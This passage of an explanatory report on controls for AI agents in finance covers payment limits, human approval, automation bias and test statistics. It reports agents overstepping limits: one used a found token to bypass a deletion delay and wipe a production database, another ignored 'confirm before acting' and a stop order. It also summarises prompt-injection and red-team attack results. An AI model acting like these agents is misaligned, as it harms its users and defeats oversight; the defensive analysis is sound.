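- **When the software adds the payment.** It must add the proposed amount before sending the money. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes a monitor that updates an agent's spending after each action and then stops the agent if it has gone over budget. With that design, the third payment would go out and the software would stop the fourth.
- **Whether pending payments count.** The payment policy in *AESP* (2026) includes outstanding commitments in its daily, weekly and monthly totals, much as the SEC has brokers count orders when they enter them.
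- **How long the period lasts.** An agent that sends two payments a day stays under £25,000 and pays the full £114,000 in six days. An additional limit of £50,000 over any seven days would stop the sixth payment.
- **Whose payments the software adds together.** If the £25,000 limit covered the whole agent, 24 ordinary invoices averaging more than about £1,040 would exceed it. A limit for each supplier avoids this but fails if the same supplier appears in the file under two names.
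- **How several rules combine.** *AESP* approves an action if any one of an agent's policies permits it. This suits a set of separate permissions, but the subsidiary intends its limits as ceilings, so a payment must pass all of them.

Traders have the same problem because they routinely split a large order (the parent order) into smaller ones (child orders) to get better prices. ESMA says that limits on child orders alone do not meet supervisory expectations, and expects firms to limit the volume or value of both parent and child orders. When an algorithm submits the child orders, the firm should also check that their running total does not exceed the parent order, in case a fault makes the algorithm repeat itself.

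For the subsidiary, the invoice is the parent and the payments are the children. A check on the invoice would have referred the £114,000 bill to a manager before the agent paid any of it, which is better than stopping the agent after it had paid £19,000. A check on the total paid against that invoice would refuse a thirteenth payment even if a manager had approved the first twelve.

Money is fairly easy to total, but information is harder because an agent can combine several harmless facts into something confidential. An agent with access to calendars, locations and e-mail could work out that two companies are discussing a merger, even if no single record mentions one. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits what an agent may piece together for a given task, and rated this requirement the least satisfied of their seven. Until such a mechanism exists, withholding access to some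 of the sources is the more reliable option.

### Looking for bypass paths

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, which provides software to rental businesses. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. The hosting company, Railway, already had a control that should have helped. When a customer deleted a database through its website, Railway waited 48 hours before carrying out the deletion, so that the customer could cancel.

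Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account of why the delay did not apply. The agent found an access token, which works like a password for software, on the user's computer. It used the token to send a delete command directly to Railway's programming interface, where deletions took effect at once. The token also gave access to everything in the customer's account, far more than the work required. Railway says it has recovered the data, and it now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions through the programming interface too.

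The firm has to start from the harmful effect and work backwards through every route that can cause it, because a test of the website alone would have shown the control working perfectly. For the insurer, this means asking the bank for a list of every login, token and file transfer that can send money from the insurer's account. The list might include an old payroll connection, an administrator's emergency login, or a supplier's authority to collect money by direct debit. The insurer can then remove each route, send it through the account check, or give it an equivalent check.

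The safest place for the rule is the component that carries out the action, where Railway eventually put it, because every route then leads to the same check. Limiting the agent's official tools is less reliable because an agent may find another route. The agent in this incident found a token and bypassed the safer routes. Abdelwahab writes that an agent cannot "go rogue" because Railway's connector for AI tools offers a fixed set of tools, but that is true only if the agent has no other route.

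### Deciding what happens when the control fails

The payment software may lose its connection to the supplier file, receive an out-of-date copy, or wait too long for an answer. The insurer has to decide in advance what the software will do in each case. For payments to suppliers, it should usually fail closed, meaning it blocks the payment, because an invoice can normally wait a few hours and money paid to a fraudster may never be recovered. Citigroup's warning on large baskets failed open when it lost its price feed.

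Failing closed can also cause harm. If the insurer's agent pays for emergency accommodation after floods, refusing every payment could leave families without a room. The insurer could let staff make payments by hand, but that creates another route to the bank, which needs its own limit, a record of who used it, and an end time. Without an end time, staff may still be using it months later.

The firm also has to decide what happens after a refusal. Tiffany and colleagues return the refusal to the agent so that it can correct itself, which saves a person from handling every mistake. But an agent may keep trying. In one of Uchibeke's setups, where no payments were allowed and the prompt told the models to attempt transfers anyway, 4,960 trials produced 9,385 refused transfers. It might be sensible to suspend the agent after three refusals on the same invoice and alert its owner. The software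 should also alert the owner when the check stops working.

### What blocking costs

Suppose a larger firm's agents carry out 100,000 actions a day and a control wrongly holds 0.5% of them. Staff then have 500 legitimate actions to review. At four minutes each, the reviews take about 33 hours a day. If reviewers cost £30 an hour, the firm spends about £1,000 a day, before counting the cost of late payments and annoyed customers.

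Harmful actions may be a small part of the queue. If ten of the 100,000 actions were harmful and the control caught them all, reviewers would see 50 legitimate actions for each harmful one. The firm could reduce the queue by making the rule more exact or relying on detection for actions it can easily reverse. If the rule is exact, reviewers may not have to check every refusal. The account check, for instance, mostly inconveniences suppliers who have changed banks, and a clerk can resolve each case by verifying the new account once.

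Koch warns that controls which destroy usability "will be bypassed in practice", so a strict control can lead users to work around it. Many tests of controls for agents do not measure this loss of usability. Uchibeke does not report how often the control refuses legitimate payments, because every message in the test came from the contest. A firm needs to measure that rate on its own ordinary work before it sets a limit.

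ESMA expects trading firms to document how they set their limits, using quantitative data, and to count how often each control triggers. If a control holds 500 legitimate actions a day, it is probably too broad. If it has not triggered all year, its limit may be too high, or it may no longer be connected to anything.

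## Human approval as a preventive control

Software can enforce only exact rules. The insurer's account check can refuse an unlisted account, but it cannot tell whether a cleaning contractor has really changed banks. A clerk can phone the contractor to find out. Firms therefore have people approve some of their agents' actions. A firm may be tempted to require approval for every action and to present the approvals as proof that nothing harmful gets through.

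### Approval and supervision

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, distinguishes approval by a "human-in-the-loop" from occasional intervention by a "human-on-the-loop". The OCC makes a similar distinction in its framework for examiners.

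Human approval is a preventive control because the software holds a payment until someone allows it. Supervision with the power to intervene is generally not preventive, since a supervisor watching instant payments go out can stop only later ones.

Telling the agent to ask for approval is not enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who instructed an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. The payment software therefore has to enforce the approval itself. It should treat silence as a refusal and compare the payment it is about to send with the one the reviewer saw, in case the agent has changed the amount or the account since.

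### Officials' doubts about human review

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026 executives at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than keeping a human in the loop. In June Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that existing frameworks were not built for autonomous agents. She called relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions "unlikely to be realistic" (Seers, 2026, Reuters). She said in the next sentence of the speech, which the law firm Burges Salmon quotes, that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks might be needed.

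Several participants at the Bank of England's roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025 made a similar point, asking for risk management to put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails (Bank of England, 2026). These firms would also save money by employing fewer reviewers.

Breeden objected to requiring approval for every action, which leaves room for requiring it for a few. The FSB took that position in its final guidance in October. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB wants more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and clear risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The FSB also dropped its June suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and now tells firms to recognise that agents do not reason like people. The guidance is not binding, but Freas, Werry and Simon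 wrote in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) that the June draft was likely to influence supervisors.

Overall accountability determines who answers for a payment to a fraudster, but a preventive control is still needed to stop the payment. Accountability also has gaps. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard argues that Britain's regime for senior managers does not provide a full answer when AI tools make decisions autonomously.

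### Why firms still need reviewers

Some laws require human involvement. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. An agent that rejects customers' claims could fall under this article, while one that pays corporate suppliers usually would not. European data protection authorities say that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Once the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply, Article 14 will require providers to design systems so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

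Supervisors also want people to stay involved in routine work. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs' AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reports that the European Banking Authority has been meeting national authorities to ensure that bankers adequately oversee the processes AI increasingly handles, including repetitive back-office tasks.

The practical argument for human reviewers is that they can use judgement and information that the software lacks. A clerk might notice, for example, that an invoice describes work at a building the insurer has sold. People also seem to exercise more judgement when they have something substantial to review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the AI developer's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single step, though this may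 just be because plans contain more to disagree with. Anthropic now has software review most of the agent's actions, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### How often reviewers catch errors

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured automation bias among 27 radiologists. The radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system, and the suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced readers' rate of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

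Those drops overstate the damage from wrong advice, because the higher figures come from cases where correct advice helped the readers. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) uses a better baseline, which is how clinicians did without advice on the cases the AI got wrong. They were right 62% of the time alone and 50% of the time with the AI's advice.

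Other studies found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, so the 7% is not a miss rate. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from West Point and the general public rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and the evidence was much weaker where experts did realistic work.

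The medical experts were weighing advice, which differs from approving an agent's next step. Three studies from 2026 tested reviewers on approving agents' actions, and the reviewers did badly in all three.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, although people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers stopped six of the 116 that it allowed. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, so an accounts clerk might do better.

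Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions, or 40%. Another group first set a standing rule for each kind of action: "allow", "ask" or "never", which would block the action outright. They saw fewer prompts (10.9 on average instead of 18) but let through about 60% of the overreaching actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the agent's requests.

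Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, varied what the reviewer saw. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Planted text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy individual invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who sees only the last step. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests:

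| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

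Each version had only 20 reviewers, so the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Reviewers at work might also do worse than these volunteers, because bad requests are much rarer there and reviewers have less reason to expect one.

### What 400 approvals a day allow

Suppose one reviewer handles 400 approval requests in an eight-hour day. Without breaks, the reviewer has 72 seconds for each request. If 20 of the requests need a five-minute telephone call, the calls take 100 minutes and the other 380 requests get 60 seconds each.

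Seventy-two seconds per request may not be enough. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers typically took about half that, but they made only 12 decisions each, and even with the best screen they approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. After an hour at 72 seconds per request, a reviewer has handled 50 requests and has 350 left.

Anthropic uses the term approval fatigue for people's tendency to stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some stop looking altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect clear (some reports had both problems).

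The insurer could instead ask for approval only where a rule cannot decide. If 5% of its 6,000 yearly invoices involve a new bank account or a large amount, the reviewer gets 300 requests a year, just over one per working day, and can spend 20 minutes on each. Yan's results suggest that fewer prompts do not by themselves make people more careful, so the insurer still has to test what the reviewer does with the extra time.

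### What an approval log leaves out

A typical approval log lists the request, the reviewer's name, the time and the decision. The entry can be the same whether the reviewer telephoned the supplier to check or approved the request without reading it. The log may also contain approvals that no person gave, if a user once told the agent not to ask again. A month without refusals may mean that all the requests were good or that the reviewer missed every bad one.

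The FSB considers oversight meaningful when people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". To show ability, the insurer needs to keep a copy of what the reviewer saw, including the original invoice and any recent change to the supplier's details. The agent's summary is not enough, because a fraudster's invoice may have influenced it. The screen layout also matters. Citigroup's trader could dismiss hundreds of warnings with one click, and Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design* suggests that the screen may have encouraged that habit.

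The insurer can most easily show that reviewers have authority by documenting real refusals that stood, even when a manager wanted the payment to go out. The file should also name anyone who can overrule the reviewer. To show what incentives reviewers have, the insurer can explain how it judges their performance. Reviewers have a reason to approve requests if their bonus depends on the number cleared, or if they have to write a paragraph to refuse but only press a button to approve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra effort.

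Rejection rates and decision times can reveal poor review, but they cannot prove that reviewers are checking requests properly. If one request in 1,000 is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%, almost the same as someone who approves everything. A reviewer who approves a 12-page invoice in three seconds hasn't read it, but one who takes two minutes may not have read it either. The FSB advises firms to investigate reviewers who consistently approve what agents recommend, and the insurer can start with decisions made too quickly for anyone to have read the documents.

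### A seeded test with 40 bad requests

The most direct evidence comes from mixing known bad requests in with real ones and counting how many the reviewer refuses. Suppose a payments team handles 400 requests a day for 20 working days, or 8,000 in all, and a tester adds two bad requests a day. Reviewers know the firm runs such tests, but not when, or which requests are tests. The payment software must block a test payment even if the reviewer approves it.

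The reviewers catch 31 of the 40, which is 77.5%. Forty is a small number, so the true catch rate could be some way from this. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, uses the formula

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the proportion caught (0.775), n is the number of tests (40) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is 0.751 ± 0.126, or about 62% to 88%. If 50 real bad requests reached these reviewers in a year, they would approve about 11 at the measured rate, and between 6 and 19 at the two ends of the interval.

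If the firm had set a target of 90%, this test would show that the reviewers were falling short, since the whole interval lies below 90%. To show that they were meeting the target, the firm would need a higher score and probably more tests. An automated check that treats every request alike needs fewer tests than a human reviewer, whose attention varies with the hour and the workload. The formula also assumes that the 40 results are independent. If one tired reviewer was responsible for all nine misses, the firm has a problem with that person's shift, and the average doesn't reflect how well that reviewer or the others performed.

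The catch rate also depends on which bad requests the tester chooses. Suppose 30 of the 40 were obvious, such as invoices with repeated numbers, and the reviewers caught 28 of them. The other ten were invoices with convincing false bank details, and the reviewers caught three. The overall rate is still 77.5%, but the reviewers missed seven of the ten frauds that the insurer employs them to stop. The firm should report the two groups separately. It should also count the legitimate requests that reviewers refused, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch all 40 bad ones.

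The FSB mentions dual authorisation for payments above a certain value. If each reviewer independently misses 22.5% of bad requests, both miss only about 5%. The share that both miss may be higher in practice, because they may look at the same uninformative screen and each may assume that the other has checked the bank details. The insurer can measure it by sending seeded requests through both reviewers and counting how many get two approvals.

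## Testing that the control stops what it should

An account check that refuses only 31 of 40 unlisted accounts has a fault that somebody needs to find, whereas a human reviewer who catches 31 of 40 bad requests may just be tired or rushed. Software controls usually fail because of a badly designed rule, a wrong setting, a lost connection or a path that bypasses the control, and no single test finds all of these. The insurer can run six kinds of test, starting with the cheapest, to find the obvious faults before paying for the more expensive tests.

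| Test | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the design | The rule would stop the harm if it worked as written | Software that does not follow the rule |
| Inspection of live settings | The control is on, with the intended limits | Bugs, and changes made the next day |
| Negative tests | The software refuses these forbidden actions | Forbidden actions that nobody tried |
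| Test of the whole chain | The systems together stop the action on this route | Other routes, and a broken control behind a working one |
| Failure of the control itself | The software refuses payments while the check is broken | Breakdowns that nobody simulated |
| Repetition by someone independent | The result does not depend on the builders' assumptions | Whatever the new tester also overlooks |

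### Reviewing the design and the live settings

Auditors often review a design through a walkthrough. They follow one transaction from its origin to the financial records, using the same documents and software as the staff, and question people at each important step. The PCAOB considers this ordinarily enough to judge design, and it encourages questions that go beyond the one transaction. At the insurer, a reviewer could follow an invoice from the mailbox to the bank and ask what would happen if the agent split it, which would expose the weakness in the $10,000 approval limit before anybody sent a test payment. A walkthrough can also reveal a missing control, which a tester working from a list of existing controls would not notice.

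Next, the insurer should read the settings from the live system, since a design document or test copy may differ from it. For the account check, the insurer should record whether the check is on, which copy of the supplier file it reads, when that copy was last current, what the software does after an error, and who can change any of this.

A setting can easily differ from its label. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 corrects an error in earlier published tests. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, had labelled some runs "without thinking", meaning without extended reasoning before answering. But Anthropic had changed a default, so newer models used thinking whenever the tester left that setting blank. Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that some test environments were connected to the internet. It had assumed they were isolated and had not checked that control.

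### Running negative tests

After each negative test of the account check, the tester should confirm with the bank that no money has left. The tester also needs to request a permitted payment and see it go through, because payment software that had lost its connection to the bank would pass every negative test.

SAPinsider's *Develop an Effective SAP Automated Controls Benchmarking Strategy* describes the same pairing of positive and negative tests for three-way matching, in which software compares a purchase order, a record of the goods received and an invoice. The tester simulates a step, runs both tests, and tries to trigger the tolerance, which is the largest mismatch the software will accept.

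The tester should send some requests directly to the payment software, using the agent's login. If the tester only emails a suspicious invoice to the agent, the agent may decline to pay it before the account check runs. The insurer might then record a successful test even if the account check was switched off.

A few awkward cases can reveal more than many repetitions of an obvious one:

- an account that belongs to a different supplier in the file;
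- an account that a clerk removed from the file that morning;
- an unlisted account number that differs from a listed one by a single digit or a leading zero;
- two identical requests that arrive at the same moment;
- payments of exactly $10,000 and of one cent more or less, to test the approval limit.

Under the insurer's rule, the software checks only whether the receiving account is in the supplier file, so it would let the agent pay the cleaning contractor's invoice into the caterer's account. The tester would have found a design fault that the review missed. The software should compare the receiving account with the one listed for the supplier on the invoice.

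Testing on the live system is the best way to learn how it behaves, but a failed test could cost real money. The insurer can reduce this risk by sending the test payment to its own account at another bank and leaving that account out of the supplier file. If the check fails, the payment goes to the insurer. Tests that could disrupt ordinary payments belong on a separate copy of the system, provided that somebody compares the copy's settings with the live ones.

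### Testing the whole chain

Citigroup's regulators criticised it for testing its systems one at a time. Two systems can each pass their own tests and still fail together, for instance if one sends amounts in pence and the next reads them as pounds. To test the whole chain, a tester e-mails a false invoice to the insurer's mailbox and follows it through the agent and the payment software to the bank. The tester then repeats this for every other route that can move money.

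A result for one component can be misleading, as one of Anthropic's coding tests shows. Fable 5.1 runs with a filter that passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and in this test the filter passed on about 64% of them. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. But with Anthropic's specific protections against prompt injection switched off, 56.87% of all attempts succeeded, all through the older model. Customers use the two models together, so a test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed the problem. The figures are not a fair comparison of the two models, because the filter chose which requests each one received.

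A test of whether a model can recognise an attack may be poor evidence of whether it will resist one. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on web pages that contained planted instructions. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the instruction while doing a task, the same model identified it as an attack in a separate test.

A test of the whole chain can also hide a fault. If the agent declines the false invoice, the tester learns nothing about the account check that follows. The insurer therefore needs to find out which control stopped each test payment and test the later controls separately.

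### Breaking the control on purpose

The insurer has decided that its payment software should fail closed, so a tester needs to break the check and see whether the software refuses the payment. On a separate copy of the software, the tester can disconnect the supplier file, replace it with last month's version, or delay its response until the request times out. Each time, the software should refuse the payment and alert the owner. The tester should then restore the connection and watch any queued payments, because the software might release them without checking them.

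Heavy traffic can also break a control. ESMA advises trading firms to test whether their systems can process twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. If the insurer's busiest hour had 60 payments, the equivalent test would send 120 in an hour. A faulty agent could send thousands, so the insurer should also find the volume at which the account check can no longer keep up and confirm that the software refuses payments above that volume.

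### Having someone independent repeat the tests

The developer who built the account check knows it best but has a personal interest in the result. Under PCAOB standards, external auditors should not use the work of people with either low objectivity or low competence.

An independent tester who only repeats the developer's script will confirm the reported results but may miss whatever the developer missed. It is better to repeat a few of the developer's tests and then design new ones. The PCAOB has auditors vary their tests from year to year, partly to make them unpredictable. If the developer knows which ten invoices the tester will send, the software may handle those ten correctly but fail on most others.

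### Why auditors may test an automated control once

Auditors often test a fully automated control once, or once for each kind of case it handles, although they would test dozens of examples of a manual control. Practitioners call this a "test of one", a phrase that does not appear in AS 2201. The PCAOB reasons that fully automated controls generally do not break down through human failure. A program that refuses an unlisted account will refuse it again if the code, settings and data are the same, whereas a clerk might compare account numbers correctly one day and skip the comparison another day.

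A single test therefore needs strong evidence that nothing has changed. Auditors who want to carry the result into later years by benchmarking look beyond the general controls over programs and access, and also consider:

- whether they can match the control to a specific program;
- how often the application changes;
- whether a reliable report lists the dates on which developers compiled the live programs.

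Benchmarking works well for purchased software if the vendor does not let customers alter the source code. Even then, auditors eventually have to retest the control and set a new baseline.

An unchanged program can produce a different result if its data change. The PCAOB gives the example of software that calculates interest from a table of rates. The account check depends on the supplier file in the same way.

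The PCAOB also describes a control that works when a file contains only positive amounts but fails when it includes credits. The British subsidiary's limit of £25,000 a day for each supplier could have this fault. If the software counted a £10,000 credit note as a negative payment, the agent could send that supplier £35,000 in a day.

This reasoning does not apply to an AI model, whose behaviour can vary between runs even when nobody has changed the model. A model that always gave the same output for the same input could still respond differently to a reworded invoice.

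A firm can support a broad claim with far fewer tests if it puts its rules in ordinary software. When the account check refuses one unlisted account, the insurer has good evidence about every other account that the code handles in the same way, whereas when the payments agent declines one fraudulent invoice, the insurer learns only about that invoice on that run.

### How much a run of successes proves

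Some controls have to use a model. Suppose the insurer adds a screener, an AI model that reads each invoice and holds any that contain planted instructions. Testing the screener once is not enough, so the insurer needs to know how many tests to run.

Let p be the share of bad invoices that the screener misses. If the tests are independent, the chance that it catches all n test invoices is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

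p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Tests without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Auditors commonly test 25 to 60 examples of a control that people perform many times a day. If the screener caught all 25 bad invoices in a test, it could still be missing as many as one in nine, at 95% confidence. If it caught all 60 in a larger test, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 4.9%, and a single miss would raise that bound to about 7.7%. Even a 1% miss rate may be too high. If 50 bad invoices arrived in a year, a screener with that rate would have about a 40% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.99^50).

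The formula requires independent tests, and running one invoice 60 times does not count as 60 independent tests. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that five attacks on an agent had an average success rate of 57% when each was tried once. After 25 attempts at each, the average rose to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, practically all the attacks would have succeeded by then. Some cases evidently resist repeated attempts while others fail quickly, so a tester needs many different invoices and should run each one several times.

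In Anthropic's browser test, no attack on Fable 5.1 with its strongest safeguards on succeeded in any of 110 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The upper bound on the success rate is 2.7% if each scenario counts as one trial, and 0.3% if each of the 1,100 attempts does. The higher figure is easier to defend because attempts at the same scenario have so much in common.

As with human reviewers, the insurer must also count the legitimate invoices that the screener wrongly holds. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the general-purpose model with the best overall detection score wrongly flagged between 13.8% and 15.1% of harmless web pages, depending on the page format. At those rates, a screener would hold roughly 830 to 900 of the insurer's 6,000 invoices each year.

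### Why the bound fails against an attacker

The formula also assumes that the test cases resemble a random draw from the cases the control will face, but fraudsters do not choose at random. Suppose the screener misses one wording in 1,000. A tester who tries 299 random wordings has a 74% chance of finding no miss, and can then correctly report that the miss rate is probably below 1%. A fraudster who tries 1,000 wordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works. The fraudster can then use that wording on every invoice, so the screener's miss rate on those invoices could be close to 100%.

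Attacks adapted to an agent can succeed far more often than fixed ones. CAISI reported in January 2025 that the strongest existing attack succeeded against an agent 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack, made for the model behind that agent, succeeded 81% of the time. That model dated from October 2024, but newer models show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues tested seven agents in 2026 and found that fixed attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent, and revised attacks on 30.66% to 95.41%. Sending a payment is more like the attacks that had to change something in a system than those that only had to produce a false answer. After revision, the attacks that had to change something succeeded at rates from 7.90% to 91.41%.

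Even with defences in place, attack success rates depend on how strong the attack is. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the highest attack success rate against each of several defences on one small model. These rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. In Anthropic's coding tests, attacks on Fable 5.1 with its prompt injection protections on succeeded in 2.05% of attempts. Against the same protections, a stronger attacker succeeded in 12.80% of attempts, and the number of scenarios with at least one success doubled from 18 to 36 out of 40. Anthropic notes that both attackers had advantages real ones usually lack, so its figures are better treated as stress-test results than as forecasts of real attacks.

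Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they keep trying. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for attacks on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate was 57.1% by the 200th attempt. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, so a firm can't assume that a good result in one setting applies to another.

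Public competitions give attackers even more attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports more than 60,000 successful policy violations from 1.8 million attacks, or about 3%. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that in a later contest with more than 250,000 attempts, at least one attack succeeded against each of 13 leading models. A low success rate gives little assurance if attackers can easily retry and need only one success.

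Controls outside the model may resist attacks better than those inside it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one such defence and found that 4.2% of standard attacks and 2.6% of adaptive attacks succeeded. The study used one hand-made adaptive attack and calls the contrast with defences inside the model "suggestive, not conclusive". The account check has a clearer advantage because wording cannot alter its comparison of two numbers. An attacker would have to get an account into the supplier file or find a way around the check, so an independent tester should test both.

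If the testers find no successful attack, they may not have been good enough. *RAISED* (2026) describes testing a defence with adaptive attacks where the search made no progress for most combinations of model and defence, and concludes that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". The insurer can check for this by having its testers attack an unprotected copy of the agent first. If they fail there too, their failure against the protected version is almost no evidence that the protection works. The test report should also give the number of attempts and the time spent, since two hours of trying is much weaker evidence than two months.

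### How long a broken control can go unnoticed

Industrial engineers have a similar problem with emergency shutdown valves. A valve may sit idle for years and seize without anybody noticing until the plant needs it. Engineers therefore test valves on a schedule and estimate the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that a valve will not work when needed.

If a single device fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour and gets a full test every T hours, its probability of failing on demand is about λT/2. The device has about a λT chance of failing between two tests, and a failure happens on average halfway through the interval, so the device then stays broken for about half of it. With a failure rate of 10^-6 per hour and yearly tests (T = 8,760 hours), the probability is 0.0044, or about one failure in 230 demands. Monthly tests would reduce it to about one in 2,700.

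People and updates can switch a software control off at unpredictable times, even though software does not wear out like a valve. Citigroup's check on duplicate orders was off for about four months before anyone noticed. Suppose something silently disables the insurer's account check once every two years on average. The check would be off about 0.5% of the time with a weekly negative test and about 21% of the time with a yearly one. The simple formula overstates the yearly figure as 25% because it is accurate only when λT is small. A weekly test payment costs little, and the insurer can automate it.

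The formula covers random hardware faults but not design errors. A design error is in every copy of the device from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. The agent can get around the $10,000 approval limit by splitting an invoice, however recently the insurer tested the limit, and testing more often with unsplit invoices will not help. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, therefore handles design errors separately, by setting requirements for how engineers specify, build and check a system. If a vendor quotes a probability of failure on demand for an AI safeguard, the buyer should ask which random failures it counts, bearing in mind that these do not include an attacker looking for a weakness.

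### Testing again after a change

European trading firms must retest an algorithm after a material change, which ESMA defines as any modification that may alter the algorithm's "behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture". The briefing lists six types of change after which it would be good practice to consider retesting. The last column applies them to the payments agent.

| Type of change | ESMA's examples | Payments agent |
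|---|---|---|
| Decision rules | How the algorithm sets price, timing or quantity | New instructions about when to pay |
| Execution | Order types, slicing or routing | Instant payments instead of overnight batches |
| Scope | New instruments, venues or asset classes | Customer refunds as well as supplier invoices |
| Risk controls | Thresholds, kill switches or alert triggers | A higher approval limit |
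| External dependencies | New suppliers, data feeds or access arrangements | A different bank connection |
| Adaptive capabilities | Retraining or modifying a machine learning component | A new version of the model |

ESMA also expects firms to test the pre-trade controls themselves, at a minimum before deployment, after a major change to an algorithm that contains them, after an event suggesting that a control may not be working, and after a market change that could make one ineffective. It considers it good practice to test them after every recalibration too. For the insurer, the equivalent of a market change might be a new kind of invoice fraud that other firms have reported.

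Small changes can add up to a large one without anyone running a test, a risk ESMA warns about with recalibrations. If the insurer raised its $10,000 approval limit by 5% every quarter, each increase might look too small to justify a test, but the limit would reach almost $18,000 after three years. The insurer can avoid this by comparing its current settings with those it last tested, instead of with last quarter's.

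A vendor's update is harder to notice because nobody at the insurer makes the change. The vendor may alter a model, the filter in front of it or a default setting without renaming the product. As the Fable 5.1 results show, one product name can also cover more than one model. The insurer can ask for advance notice and a fixed version, and run the same set of test invoices every week to catch unannounced changes. An update to the agent's model does not alter the code of the account check, so the insurer need not repeat every test of that code. If the vendor changes the screener's model, the insurer needs to retest the screener. After either change, it needs to test the whole chain again. ESMA holds trading firms responsible for testing their pre-trade controls even when another company supplies the trading system.

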